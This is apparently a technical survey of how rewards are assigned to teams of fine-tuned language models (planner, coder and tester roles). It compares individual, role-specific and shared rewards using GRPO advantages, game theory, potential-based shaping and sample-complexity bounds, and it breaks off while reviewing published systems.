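# Individual, role-specific and shared rewards for teams of fine-tuned language models

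## Background: training several language models and deciding who is rewarded for what

Multi-agent reinforcement learning for language models trains several models, or several differently prompted copies of one model, to carry out a task together. Each model or copy is called an agent, and most agents have a role in the team, such as planner, coder, tester or verifier. The agents attempt a task, and a program or another model gives the result a numerical score, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts each model's weights (its numerical parameters) so that outputs with high rewards become more likely.

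Training a single model involves one output to score and one model that learns from the score, but the designer of a team must choose which score each agent learns from. This can be a score for the agent's own output, a score written for its role, or one score for what the team produced. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue for the single team score in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They introduce MAGRPO (Multi-Agent Group Relative Policy Optimization), which trains every agent on one joint reward, and criticise the separate rewards that earlier work typically used.

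### A coder and a tester

Mathematics and programming suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models on such problems. The models tried different approaches and received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise (Science News, *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*).

*Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a team of two agents, a coder and a tester. The coder reads a programming problem and writes a program. The tester reads the same problem and writes unit tests, which run the program on a chosen input and compare the output with the expected one. Both then revise their work, for up to four turns, until the program passes the tests. A wrong program can pass tests that contain the same mistake, so scoring uses trusted tests and a trusted solution from the training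 data, which the agents don't see.

Zhao and colleagues computed three scores from these materials. The team's score is the share of trusted tests that the program passes. The coder's score is the pass rate of its code. The tester's score is the rate at which the trusted solution passes the tester's tests, so a test that rejects a correct answer lowers the tester's score.

### The reward schemes in formulas

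We write $x$ for the task, $y_i$ for the output of agent $i$, and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ for the outputs of all $n$ agents. The schemes differ in how they produce $r_i$, the reward that agent $i$ learns from.

An individual reward scores each agent's own output by the same rule, $r_i = f(x, y_i)$. It fits teams whose members all do the same job. If three agents debate a maths problem, each can receive a reward of 1 when its own final answer is right.

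A role-specific reward applies a different rule to each role, $r_i = f_{\rho(i)}(x, y)$, where $\rho(i)$ is the role of agent $i$. Many papers use the term "role-conditioned" instead. The tester's score above is a role-specific reward, but it is also computed from the tester's own output alone, so individual and role-specific rewards can overlap.

A shared reward gives every agent the same number for the joint result, $r_1 = \dots = r_n = R(x, y)$. Papers also call it a team, joint or collective reward.

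A mixed reward adds the two kinds together. Zhao and colleagues used

$$r_i = \alpha R(x, y) + r_i^{\text{loc}}$$

where $r_i^{\text{loc}}$ is the agent's own score and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the team's result. They set $\alpha = 1$ and did not tune it.

Systems often combine several types of reward. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) tagged 84 works by reward type and found a classifiable reward in 51. Of those, 15 combined several types, 10 used a shared reward, 4 an individual one and 3 a purely role-specific one. Most of the others rewarded things such as good delegation or a verifier's approval. Zhang chose the works by hand, so the counts do not measure how widespread each scheme is, but they suggest that comparing only pure team rewards with pure role rewards would leave out much of what people build.

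Zhang also lists free-riding, the characteristic weakness of a shared reward, in which an agent that contributes almost nothing still receives the full reward. Researchers call such an agent lazy. The underlying difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out how much each agent or action contributed to a joint result.

### The advantage, with numbers

Training algorithms usually use the advantage rather than the raw reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as a measure of how much better an action is than the average one in the same situation. This comparison matters because a reward of 1 carries far more information on a problem that the team nearly always fails than on one it solves every time.

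GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the method from which MAGRPO takes its name, estimates that average by brute force. The model answers the same prompt $G$ times, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's mean:

$$A^{(g)} = R^{(g)} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} R^{(k)}$$

Standard GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, but MAGRPO and the example below do not. The sign of the advantage matters most. A positive advantage means that an answer scored above the group mean, as *OR Else* (2026) puts it, and a negative one means that it scored below. The update makes the words of an above-average answer more probable and those of a below-average answer less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. In a team, each agent's update covers only the words it wrote, but under a shared reward the same advantage multiplies every agent's update.

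In *Stronger-MAS*, the coder's own score and the team's score measure nearly the same thing, so they can't differ much. Suppose instead that the team must produce both a program and tests, and earns a reward of 1 only if the program is correct and the tests are valid. The team makes four joint attempts at one problem.

| Attempt | Program | Tests | Team reward | Coder's own reward | Coder's advantage under the shared reward | Coder's advantage under its own reward |
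|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | valid | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| 2 | wrong | valid | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| 3 | correct | invalid | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| 4 | correct | valid | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.25 |

The team rewards average 0.5 and the coder's own rewards average 0.75. On the third attempt, the coder wrote a correct program but the tester spoiled the result. With the shared reward, the coder's advantage is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the update makes that correct program less likely. With the coder's own reward, the advantage is 1 − 0.75 = +0.25, so the update makes the program more likely. Dividing by the standard deviation would change the advantages to −1 and about +0.58, but their signs would stay the same.

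The shared reward still favours correct programs if the tester's mistakes have nothing to do with the program. Only a correct program can earn the team reward, and it does so whenever the tests are valid. The tester's mistakes average out over many attempts, but they add noise, so the coder needs more attempts to learn. The coder's own reward avoids that noise but ignores how the coder affects the tester. For example, the coder loses none of its own reward for writing a program so convoluted that the tester misreads it.

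A mixed reward still requires a choice, because the weight $\alpha$ determines whether the coder learns to repeat or avoid its program from the third attempt. With the formula above, the coder's advantage on that attempt is $-0.5\alpha + 0.25$, which is −0.25 at $\alpha = 1$, zero at $\alpha = 0.5$, and positive below 0.5.

Separate scores would also help if the tester had failed on all four attempts. With a team reward, every attempt would score 0, so every advantage would be 0 and the coder would learn nothing from the problem. The coder's own rewards would still distinguish the good programs from the bad one.

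### Rewards, weights and baselines

Papers on language-model teams often describe a method as "shared" or "role-conditioned" with little emphasis on exactly what the agents share or what depends on the role. It may be the reward, the weights, or the baseline (the average that the algorithm subtracts to get the advantage). A designer can set each of these independently.

Sharing weights, or parameter sharing, means that one network plays several roles. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, notes that many methods for cooperative teams do this. With language models, sharing requires only a different prompt for each role. Zhao and colleagues trained their teams with shared weights and with separate weights under the same reward scheme. For the smaller of their two models (1.7 billion parameters), separate weights did better on the programming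 benchmark LiveCodeBench (24.0% against 20.9%), and shared weights did better on the maths benchmark OlympiadBench (39.6% against 35.2%). Their explanation is that coding and testing are distinct skills, whereas the two maths roles, a reasoner and a tool user, overlap enough that training on one role's data helps the other. That seems plausible, but two benchmarks are weak evidence for it.

The baseline is easier to overlook. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, kept one shared reward for the whole team and gave each agent its own baseline:

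$$A^{i,k} = \frac{R^i - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $R^i$ is the team's reward on attempt $i$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that reward over the steps at which agent $k$ acted. The means can differ between agents even though they share the reward, because some agents act more often than others. Suppose that in the example the coder acts once per attempt, and the tester acts once in each successful attempt and twice in each failed one. The coder's baseline is then 0.5, while the tester's is 2/6, or about 0.33, because each failed attempt counts twice in the tester's mean.

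Feng and colleagues showed mathematically that using one baseline for all agents can inflate the updates of agents whose average rewards are far from it, which can destabilise training. Giving each agent its own baseline improved average accuracy over standard GRPO by 5.6% on maths and 15.2% on multi-step search. The reward was unchanged, and the experiments covered both shared and separate weights.

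Giving each agent its own baseline has much less effect than giving it its own reward. When the team's reward is always 0 or 1, a failed attempt earns 0, which can't exceed an average of such rewards, whichever agent's average the algorithm uses. The coder's advantage on the third attempt therefore stays negative under any such baseline, and it became positive only when the coder had its own reward.

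In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind MAGRPO, built nearly the opposite combination. They trained one set of weights to play both sides of two-player games such as noughts and crosses and a simplified form of poker. One player's gain is the other's loss, so $R_1 = -R_0$. Each role in each game has its own baseline, a running average of that role's rewards, because the player who moves first in noughts and crosses has an edge unrelated to skill. Without those baselines, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps. In this technique, called "role-conditioned advantage estimation", the baseline depends on the role, while the reward is simply the result of the game.

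### Markov games and Dec-POMDPs

Two formal models underlie most of this literature, and they differ on exactly the point at issue.

A Markov game consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the next state after the agents act, and a separate reward function $r_i$ for each agent. The reward functions may be identical, conflict completely or partly overlap. Zhao and colleagues describe their coder and tester as a Markov game, and SPIRAL uses the special case in which two players' rewards sum to zero.

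A Dec-POMDP, or decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, has one reward function for the whole team. Amato defines it as a tuple

$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{O_i\}, O, H, \gamma \rangle$$

$I$ is the set of agents, $S$ the set of states, and $A_i$ the set of actions open to agent $i$. $T$ gives the probability of each next state. $R(s, a)$ is the joint reward for taking the joint action $a$ in state $s$. No agent sees the state itself. Agent $i$ receives an observation from the set $O_i$, with probabilities that $O$ specifies. $H$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. In the version for language models that Liu and colleagues use for MAGRPO, an observation is a prompt, an action is a complete response, and $H$ is the limit on the number of turns. They drop the discount and look for the set of policies, one per agent, that maximises the expected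 total of the joint reward:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Each policy $\pi_i$ may use only what agent $i$ has seen and done, so the coder cannot see the tester's prompt, and neither agent can see the trusted tests. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) and *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) both still start from a Dec-POMDP with one team reward.

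A common reward removes conflict between the agents' goals, but finding the best joint policy over a fixed number of steps is still NEXP-complete, which Amato describes as essentially doubly exponential. The corresponding problem for a single agent that sees the whole state takes only polynomial time.

Choosing the Dec-POMDP also means, by definition, that the agents share one reward function. Amato describes a system in which a manager and its workers have different reward functions, and says the problem "is no longer a Dec-POMDP". The shared reward defines the team's goal, but a designer can pursue that goal while training the agents on different rewards. Amato's survey includes one such method, LIIR (Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward), which learns a separate extra reward for each agent and adjusts those rewards to raise the team's return. So someone who accepts that only the joint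 result counts can still ask whether role rewards are a good way to improve it.

### The case against separate rewards

Liu and colleagues mostly argue against individual and role-specific rewards. They write that these rewards often need "careful manual specification" and that the reasoning behind them is "rarely well justified". They also argue that conflicting incentives can hinder coordination, whereas a joint reward lets agents specialise as the task requires, without elaborate prompts or reward design. They add that agents trained independently lack convergence guarantees. This objection concerns how the agents update at least as much as which rewards they receive.

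One of their examples fits badly. Among the methods that need carefully curated rewards for each individual or role, they cite SPIRAL. Its rewards come straight from who won the game, its stated aim is to avoid reward engineering for each domain, and its agents have opposed incentives because they are opponents. The criticism may still hold for teams that are meant to cooperate, but it bundles together claims that need different evidence:

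1. Role rewards are costly to specify. This is a comparison, because somebody has to write the joint reward too. The relevant cost is the extra work that separate rewards demand.
2. Designers seldom give a rationale for them. This is a claim about the published literature, and reading the specifications can test it. A reward without a stated rationale may still work well.
3. They can misalign the agents. As worded, a single example would prove it, so the useful questions are under what conditions it happens and how much damage it does. The tester's score in *Stronger-MAS* shows how it might. The trusted solution passes any test that is too weak to catch a mistake, so on that score alone a tester could earn full marks with tests that are of no use to the coder.

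## Theory: when separate rewards serve the team and when they work against it

The simple game below uses made-up numbers to examine the warning about conflicting incentives. Each of the two agents either helps its partner, for instance by writing functions the partner can reuse, or works alone on its own part. The team reward is based on the joint product, so it need not equal the sum of the agents' own rewards.

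| Choices | Agent 1's own reward | Agent 2's own reward | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both help | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Agent 1 works alone, agent 2 helps | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Agent 1 helps, agent 2 works alone | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Both work alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose each agent learns from its own reward. If its partner helps, it earns 0.7 by working alone and 0.6 by helping. If its partner works alone, it earns 0.5 by working alone and 0.2 by helping. Working alone is therefore a dominant choice, meaning that it pays better whatever the partner does. Both agents learn it, and the team scores 0.5 when it could have scored 1.0. Each agent also ends up with less than the 0.6 it would have earned if both had helped, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. (Park, Han and colleagues (2025) use a related game in their work on MAPoRL, a method for training several models to collaborate.)

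If both agents receive the team reward instead, mutual help is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its behaviour while the others keep theirs. An agent that switches to working alone cuts its reward from 1.0 to 0.4. Both agents working alone is also an equilibrium, because if one starts to help while the other continues alone, the reward falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The shared reward therefore removes the conflict of interest but does not guarantee that the agents coordinate.

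The equilibrium they reach depends on how often they help at the start. If the partner helps with probability $p$, helping earns $0.4 + 0.6p$ on average and working alone earns $0.5 - 0.1p$, so helping earns more once $p$ exceeds 1/7, or about 14%. Two models that each help in 20% of their attempts will tend to learn to help more, while two that help in 5% will tend to learn to stop. A prompt that asks the agents to help could therefore decide the outcome, even though it doesn't change the reward.

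A mixed reward falls between individual and shared rewards. Under the formula that Zhao and colleagues used, with weight $\alpha$ on the team's result, mutual help is stable only if $\alpha$ exceeds 1/6. At their setting of $\alpha = 1$, helping gives an agent more reward than working alone once its partner helps in more than 44% of attempts, a much higher threshold than 14%. Both agents working alone remains stable at every $\alpha$.

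Liu and colleagues work through a similar example in an appendix. Two agents each choose action A or B. The team earns 10 if both choose A, 7 if their choices differ and 0 if both choose B. They divide these totals into individual rewards in two ways, both of which give each agent 5 when both choose A. Under one split, when the choices differ, the agent that chose B gets 4 and the other gets 3. Choosing A is then always better for each agent, so the team earns 10. Under the other split, the agent that chose B gets 6 and the other gets 1. Each agent then prefers B whenever its partner chooses A. The agents either settle on different actions, which earns the team 7, or each choose at random with equal odds, which earns it 6 on average.

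This proves that individual rewards can misalign a team, but also that they don't have to. However, the appendix applies different standards to the two kinds of reward. For individual rewards it analyzes the equilibria, where learning may settle, while for the shared reward it analyzes the best joint policy, where the designer wants learning to settle. The difference doesn't matter in this game, because both agents choosing A is the only equilibrium under the shared reward. It would matter in the helping game, where a shared reward leaves a second equilibrium worth half as much.

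### When separate rewards are safe

In the appendix's good split, an agent's own reward and the team's reward always move in the same direction when that agent alone changes its choice. In the bad split, an agent that switches from A to B while its partner stays with A raises its own reward by 1 but lowers the team's by 3.

Game theorists have a general version of this condition. In a potential game, a single function $\Phi$ tracks what every agent gains or loses by changing its own behaviour. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define it for Markov games. Write $V^i$ for agent $i$'s expected total reward, $\pi_i$ and $\pi_i'$ for two policies it might follow, and $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone else. From every starting state, it must hold that

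$$\Phi(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = V^i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V^i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

Equivalently, $V^i = \Phi + U^i(\pi_{-i})$, where $\Phi$ is the same for all agents and agent $i$ can't influence $U^i$. If all agents share one reward, $\Phi$ is the team's expected total. Separate rewards are as safe as a shared one when $\Phi$ is still the team's total, that is, when each agent receives the team's reward plus or minus something it can't influence. Difference rewards, which subtract an estimate of what the team would have scored without the agent's contribution, can have this form.

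Few hand-written role rewards will meet such an exact condition. Leonardos and colleagues also define an ordinal version, in which $\Phi$ and the agent's own value need only rise and fall together. The coder and tester from the numerical example in the background section meet this weaker condition if the tester writes valid tests with the same probability, $p_t$, whatever the program looks like. If the coder writes a correct program with probability $p_c$, the team's expected reward is then $p_c p_t$. As long as neither probability is zero, anything that raises $p_c$ raises both the coder's own reward and the team's, and the same holds for the tester and $p_t$. The assumption fails if the coder's style affects the tester's work.

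Rewards in a potential game can still work against the team, because $\Phi$ may track something other than the team's result. The helping game with individual rewards is an example. If $\Phi = 0$ when both agents help, it rises to 0.1 when one agent leaves to work alone, because that agent gains 0.1. It rises to 0.4 when the other agent follows, because that agent gains 0.3. $\Phi$ is therefore highest when neither agent helps.

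In multi-turn tasks, separate rewards can also create conflict over which state comes next. Leonardos and colleagues give an example with two agents, A and B, and two states. Whatever actions the agents take, A receives 2 points per step and B receives nothing in one state, and the reverse happens in the other. The agents have nothing to compete over within either state, but their actions jointly determine the next one. Each therefore tries to reach the state where it receives points, and no pair of fixed, non-random policies is stable. A designer who checked role rewards one turn at a time would miss this kind of conflict.

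### Bonuses that leave the equilibria unchanged

Many role rewards serve as hints. The designer rewards an intermediate step, such as a plausible plan or a useful test, because it tends to come before success. Adding such rewards to the main reward is called reward shaping, and one form of it has a proven guarantee.

In potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state $s$ a number $\psi(s)$ for how promising it looks. An agent that moves from $s$ to $s'$ receives the bonus $\gamma\psi(s') - \psi(s)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. (Despite the name, $\psi$ rates states of the task, whereas the $\Phi$ of a potential game rates joint policies.) Over a whole episode the bonuses almost entirely cancel:

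$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\psi(s_{t+1}) - \psi(s_t)\right] = -\psi(s_0)$$

The term for each later state is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so the two cancel. Only the starting state's term remains, and the agent can't change it, so the bonuses add up to the same total whatever the agent does. In an episode that stops after $H$ steps, as language-model episodes do, the term $\gamma^H\psi(s_H)$ also remains. Setting $\psi$ to zero in every final state removes it.

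Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential-based bonuses leave a lone agent's best policies unchanged. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the result to several learners, showing that the bonuses leave the Nash equilibria unchanged however many agents receive them. Because the proof treats one agent at a time, each agent can have a different potential function $\psi$. A designer could therefore start from a shared reward, give the planner and the coder quite different bonuses, and keep the equilibria of the shared game, so role-specific rewards don't have to introduce conflict.

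The bonuses can change which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this on a small game with simple table-based learners. One agent first chooses between a safe route worth 9 and a risky one. On the risky route, both agents earn 10 if they pick the same action and lose 10 if they don't. Without shaping, the learners settled on the 10-point outcome 72% of the time. A helpful $\psi$ raised that to 100%, while a misleading $\psi$, which gave the mismatched state the highest value, lowered it to 0%. Even with the misleading $\psi$, the learners took the safe route rather than learning to mismatch, because mismatching isn't an equilibrium and no potential-based bonus can make it one.

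An ordinary bonus can change what agents learn to do. When Devlin and Kudenko gave agents a flat 30 points for entering the mismatched state, the agents learned to mismatch and accept the 10-point loss.

The original proofs assumed that $\psi$ stays fixed during learning, which is not true if a language model keeps revising it. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) shows that the guarantee still holds for a changing potential if the bonus uses the value of each state at the time the agent is there. The same number is then added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so the sum still cancels. The guarantee fails if the potential changes between those two calculations. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is therefore stricter than necessary in requiring a fixed potential. It notes that changing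 weights produced by a language model violate this requirement.

Most practical shaping consists of event bonuses with no such protection, as Urgun and Gungor (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*. They tested how much the allocation of these bonuses can hurt a team in Overcooked, a cooking game. In the layout they used, a counter separates two chefs, so one has to pass ingredients to the other. The chefs were small neural networks, trained with two versions of the reward. Both versions split the 20 points for a correct soup equally and gave the same bonuses for placing an ingredient in the pot, picking up a useful dish and collecting a cooked soup. The mean score over five training runs was 65.6 when the chefs shared the bonuses and 0.4 when only the acting chef received them.

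Urgun and Gungor explain that the supplier stopped passing ingredients once it earned no share of the bonus for placing them. It still had a reason to cooperate, since it would have received half of the points for every correct soup. But agents trained on those points alone scored 0, so correct soups were probably too rare to learn from. If so, the individual bonuses did harm by affecting what the agents learned, and calculating the equilibria would not have revealed it. This problem can't arise under a fully shared reward, which counts a bonus the same whichever chef earns it.

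### The price of sharing

The noise that teammates add to a shared reward grows with the size of the team, as a simple model shows.

Let the team reward be a sum of contributions, $R = c_1 + \dots + c_n$. For a given task, the contributions vary independently from attempt to attempt, each with variance $\sigma^2$. Suppose agent $i$ can give two kinds of answer, and one of them contributes $\Delta$ more on average. The difference shows up in full in both rewards: the average of $c_i$ rises by $\Delta$, and so does the average of $R$. But $c_i$ has a noise variance of $\sigma^2$, whereas $R$ has

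$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \sigma^2 + \dots + \sigma^2 = n\sigma^2$$

After $m$ attempts with each kind of answer, the estimated difference in the team reward has variance $2n\sigma^2/m$. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2n\sigma^2/m}} = \frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{m}{2n}}$$

To keep this ratio constant, $m$ must grow in proportion to $n$. If $\Delta = 0.1$, $\sigma = 0.3$ and the difference must be twice its standard error, the agent needs 72 attempts of each kind with its own reward. With a shared reward, it needs 144 in a team of two and 720 in a team of ten.

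Changing $R$ from the sum of the agents' contributions to their average doesn't help, because it shrinks the agent's effect and the standard deviation of the noise by the same factor. Subtracting the group mean, as GRPO and MAGRPO do, removes whatever all attempts at a task have in common, such as its difficulty. The noise from teammates remains because their outputs still differ between attempts.

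Rewards that require every agent to succeed are harder still. If an agent has nine teammates that each succeed independently 80% of the time, all nine succeed in only 13% of attempts. An agent that raises its own success rate by 10 percentage points then raises the team's by about 1.3 percentage points.

*Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* reports that current methods for training language-model teams, which estimate expected rewards by averaging sampled attempts, have high variance and so need more samples. Teammates may not cause most of this variance, since a single model's sampled answers also vary a good deal. Difference rewards and Shapley values are meant to remove the part teammates do cause while keeping the team's goal.

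More attempts can average out the noise in a shared reward, but with a badly chosen individual reward they only make the agents better at the wrong thing. In the helping game, individually rewarded agents with unlimited data would reliably learn to work alone. The case for separate rewards is therefore strongest in large teams whose members' work barely interacts, because the noise is high and the agents have little to conflict over.

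### Convergence guarantees

Liu and colleagues cite Tan's *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (1993) for their objection that individually rewarded methods lack convergence guarantees. Tan experimentally compared agents that learn independently with agents that share what they sense, their past episodes or what they have learned. The sharing agents could do significantly better on joint tasks, although they sometimes learned slowly at first. Tan uses "cooperative" to mean sharing information, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether a team should share its reward.

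Devlin and Kudenko explain the problem of non-stationarity. An independent learner treats its teammates as part of its environment, so as they learn, the same action in the same situation starts to have different consequences. The standard convergence proof for Q-learning, a basic single-agent method, no longer applies because it assumes that those consequences have fixed probabilities.

This shows that one proof fails, but learning may still work. Lee, Subramanian and Crowley (2021), in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, note that independent algorithms are not theoretically guaranteed to find the best policy, but that earlier work had reported good results in some domains and bad ones in others.

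The argument also applies whatever the rewards are. MAGRPO updates each model separately while the others are also changing, so its agents face a changing environment, just as individually rewarded agents do.

Leonardos and colleagues later proved a guarantee for independent policy gradient, in which each agent repeatedly adjusts its policy in the direction that raises its own expected reward. When all agents learn this way at once in any Markov potential game, they reach an $\varepsilon$-Nash policy within $O(1/\varepsilon^2)$ steps. Under such a policy, no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its own policy alone. If the agents estimate the direction from samples, the bound becomes $O(1/\varepsilon^6)$, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by 64 instead of 4.

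The proof works because each agent's gradient equals the corresponding part of the gradient of $\Phi$, so the agents' separate updates together perform gradient ascent on $\Phi$. Teams with identical rewards are a special case in which $\Phi$ is the team's return.

So the objection is too broad, and at least for the helping game, it also points to the wrong weakness. With individual rewards, that game is a potential game, so the agents are guaranteed to converge, but they converge on working alone. With a shared reward, they are also guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but it may be the bad one. Leonardos and colleagues say that their result doesn't ensure the highest value of $\Phi$.

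The objection still has some merit. A shared reward always gives the agents a single function to maximize, while separate rewards do so only if they happen to be compatible. Outside potential games, independent updates can cycle. A coder trained to slip bugs past a tester and a tester trained to catch them might keep reacting to each other without settling. Even with directly opposed rewards, though, training can converge. Leonardos and colleagues cite an earlier proof that independent policy gradient does so in two-player zero-sum games, which include SPIRAL's games.

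These theorems apply only weakly to language models. Leonardos and colleagues assume that each agent sees the state and stores its policy as a table, with one adjustable probability for every action in every state. Their bound on the number of steps is proportional to the number of actions. If an action is a complete response, as in MAGRPO, ten-token answers from a vocabulary of 50,000 give about $10^{47}$ actions. The proof also relies on the table to guarantee that an agent whose policy no longer improves under small changes has found its best response to the others, and a neural network does not guarantee this.

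Shared-reward training of language models has no stronger guarantee. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that a Dec-POMDP always has an optimal joint policy, and Amato adds that at least one such policy involves no randomness. These results establish only that the policy exists, and finding it is the NEXP-complete problem described earlier. Liu and colleagues present training curves for MAGRPO but no convergence theorem. Given smooth objectives and small enough steps, standard optimisation theory would guarantee at most that training reaches a point where small changes to the weights no longer raise the joint reward.

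A shared reward doesn't guarantee stable training in practice either. Feng and colleagues traced instability to a common baseline in teams that had one shared reward. Zhang describes their per-agent normalisation as restoring convergence, but this refers to training runs, not a proof.

### Dividing a task whose parts depend on one another

The results so far assume that there is already a team. Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, ask when it makes sense to train several agents instead of one. They analyse sample complexity, the number of training samples sufficient to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable reward with a chosen level of confidence.

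In their model, $K$ agents write successive segments of an answer, each seeing the earlier segments. The team's reward is the average of the $K$ segment scores. If the segments are independent, each score depends only on the prompt and that agent's own segment. If they are dependent, a score also depends on the earlier segments. For example, a program may be good only if it fits the plan in an earlier segment.

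Su and Wu assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the models' parameters and output lengths are bounded, and that a small change in the parameters causes only a small change in the output probabilities. They also assume that prompts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution and that the learner finds the policy with the highest average reward on its samples. They do not analyze any particular training algorithm.

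Let $d$ be the effective number of trainable parameters of a single model and $d_i$ that of agent $i$. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bounds are

$$N_{\text{single}} \sim \frac{d}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad N_{\text{independent}} \sim \frac{\max_i d_i}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad N_{\text{dependent}} \sim \frac{K^2 \sum_i d_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

When the parts are independent, the team needs only as many samples as the hardest part requires, but when they are dependent, it needs the sum over all parts, multiplied by $K^2$. Su and Wu attribute the extra factor to early agents' errors, which later agents can amplify. The bounds for a team of three compare with a single model's as follows.

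| Size of each agent | Independent parts | Dependent parts |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the single model | 1/3 as many samples | 9 times as many |
| Same as the single model | About the same | 27 times as many |

By this calculation, a team of three equal agents with dependent parts would match a single model only if each agent had about a twenty-seventh as many trainable parameters as that model. In teams of separately trained full-size models, each agent has far more than that.

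These figures are upper bounds on the number of samples needed, and the true number may be far smaller. Comparing two upper bounds can't establish that a team learns more slowly, although Su and Wu write as if the condition for an advantage were exact.

They also consider a designer who scores the parts independently even though they depend on one another. Let $\eta$ be the largest gap between the resulting reward and the true one. The bound then has $(\varepsilon - 2\eta)^2$ in place of $\varepsilon^2$. For a target of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a gap of 0.02 multiplies the bound by about 2.8, and a gap of 0.04 multiplies it by 25. With a gap of 0.05 or more, there is no guarantee for any number of samples. A simpler reward trades less noise for more misalignment, so it can save samples only while its error is small compared with the accuracy the designer wants.

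Su and Wu found the same pattern in experiments on synthetic regression problems and on GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, with a language model of 1.5 billion parameters. They made independent tasks by joining several questions, and dependent ones by splitting a solution into a thinking step and a solving step. Separate agents learned more efficiently on the independent tasks, while the single model did better on the dependent ones. However, joining unrelated questions creates a very favourable case for a team, and teams of planners, coders and testers look much more like the split between thinking and solving.

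The learner in this analysis always maximises the average of all the segment scores, so no agent pursues its own score at another's expense. In the helping game, that average is highest, at 0.6, when both agents help, so the learner would choose mutual help. The prisoner's dilemma appears only when each agent maximises its own reward separately. The analysis therefore doesn't establish which reward each agent in a team should receive.

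## How published systems have rewarded each agent or role

Liu and colleagues claim in the MAGRPO paper that designers seldom justify separate rewards, and they cite four works as examples of individual or role-conditioned rewards: SPIRAL, Multiagent Finetuning, a document-retrieval system and MARTI. Only the retrieval system clearly has reward terms that its designers wrote for each role, and they added those terms to a shared score.

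*MARTI* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is hard to classify because it is an open-source framework for building multi-agent systems. It runs the agents' interactions centrally and distributes the training of their policies. The reward can come from a rule that checks an answer or from a language model that grades it, and either source could score one agent or the whole team. The label "individual or role-conditioned" can therefore fit a particular set-up but is of little use for describing the framework. The paper's main finding is that multi-agent systems beat single-agent ones on mathematical tasks, which doesn't show how a team should divide its reward.

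### Rewards from games and votes

In SPIRAL, Liu and colleagues trained one model against itself. At the end of each game, each player receives 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss, with no reward before then. This is an individual reward, with the same rule for both players, and the designers did not need to write anything beyond the rules of the game.

Only the baseline depends on the role. A single baseline for both players would be zero because their rewards sum to zero, so subtracting it would change nothing. Suppose the first player wins 60% of games and loses the rest. Its average reward is 0.2 and its opponent's is −0.2. With a separate baseline for each role, a win has an advantage of 0.8 for the first player and 1.2 for the second, which had the harder task. Without separate baselines, the model's outputs as first player receive positive updates on average because it moved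 first. This effect cancels out over enough games, but it adds noise to every update.

A model with 4 billion parameters averaged 44.5% on eight reasoning benchmarks after training on noughts and crosses, simplified poker and a negotiation game, up from 34.0% before. Supervised fine-tuning on 25,000 game records from a larger model reached only 39.7%. In a separate test of role-specific baselines, the version trained with them rose from 40% to 47% on general reasoning, while the version trained without them stopped writing out its reasoning and fell from 44% to 40%. Both versions had the same reward, so the test is evidence for role-specific baselines, not role-specific rewards.

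MARSHAL, a later self-play method, also estimates advantages separately for each player role (NICS-efc Lab, 2026). In its slides, the lab reports gains of up to 10.0% on AIME, a mathematics competition, after placing its game-trained models in existing multi-agent systems.

*Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce chosen examples, rather than reinforcement learning. Three agents answer a question, read a summary of one another's answers and answer again. A majority vote in the last round decides the team's answer.

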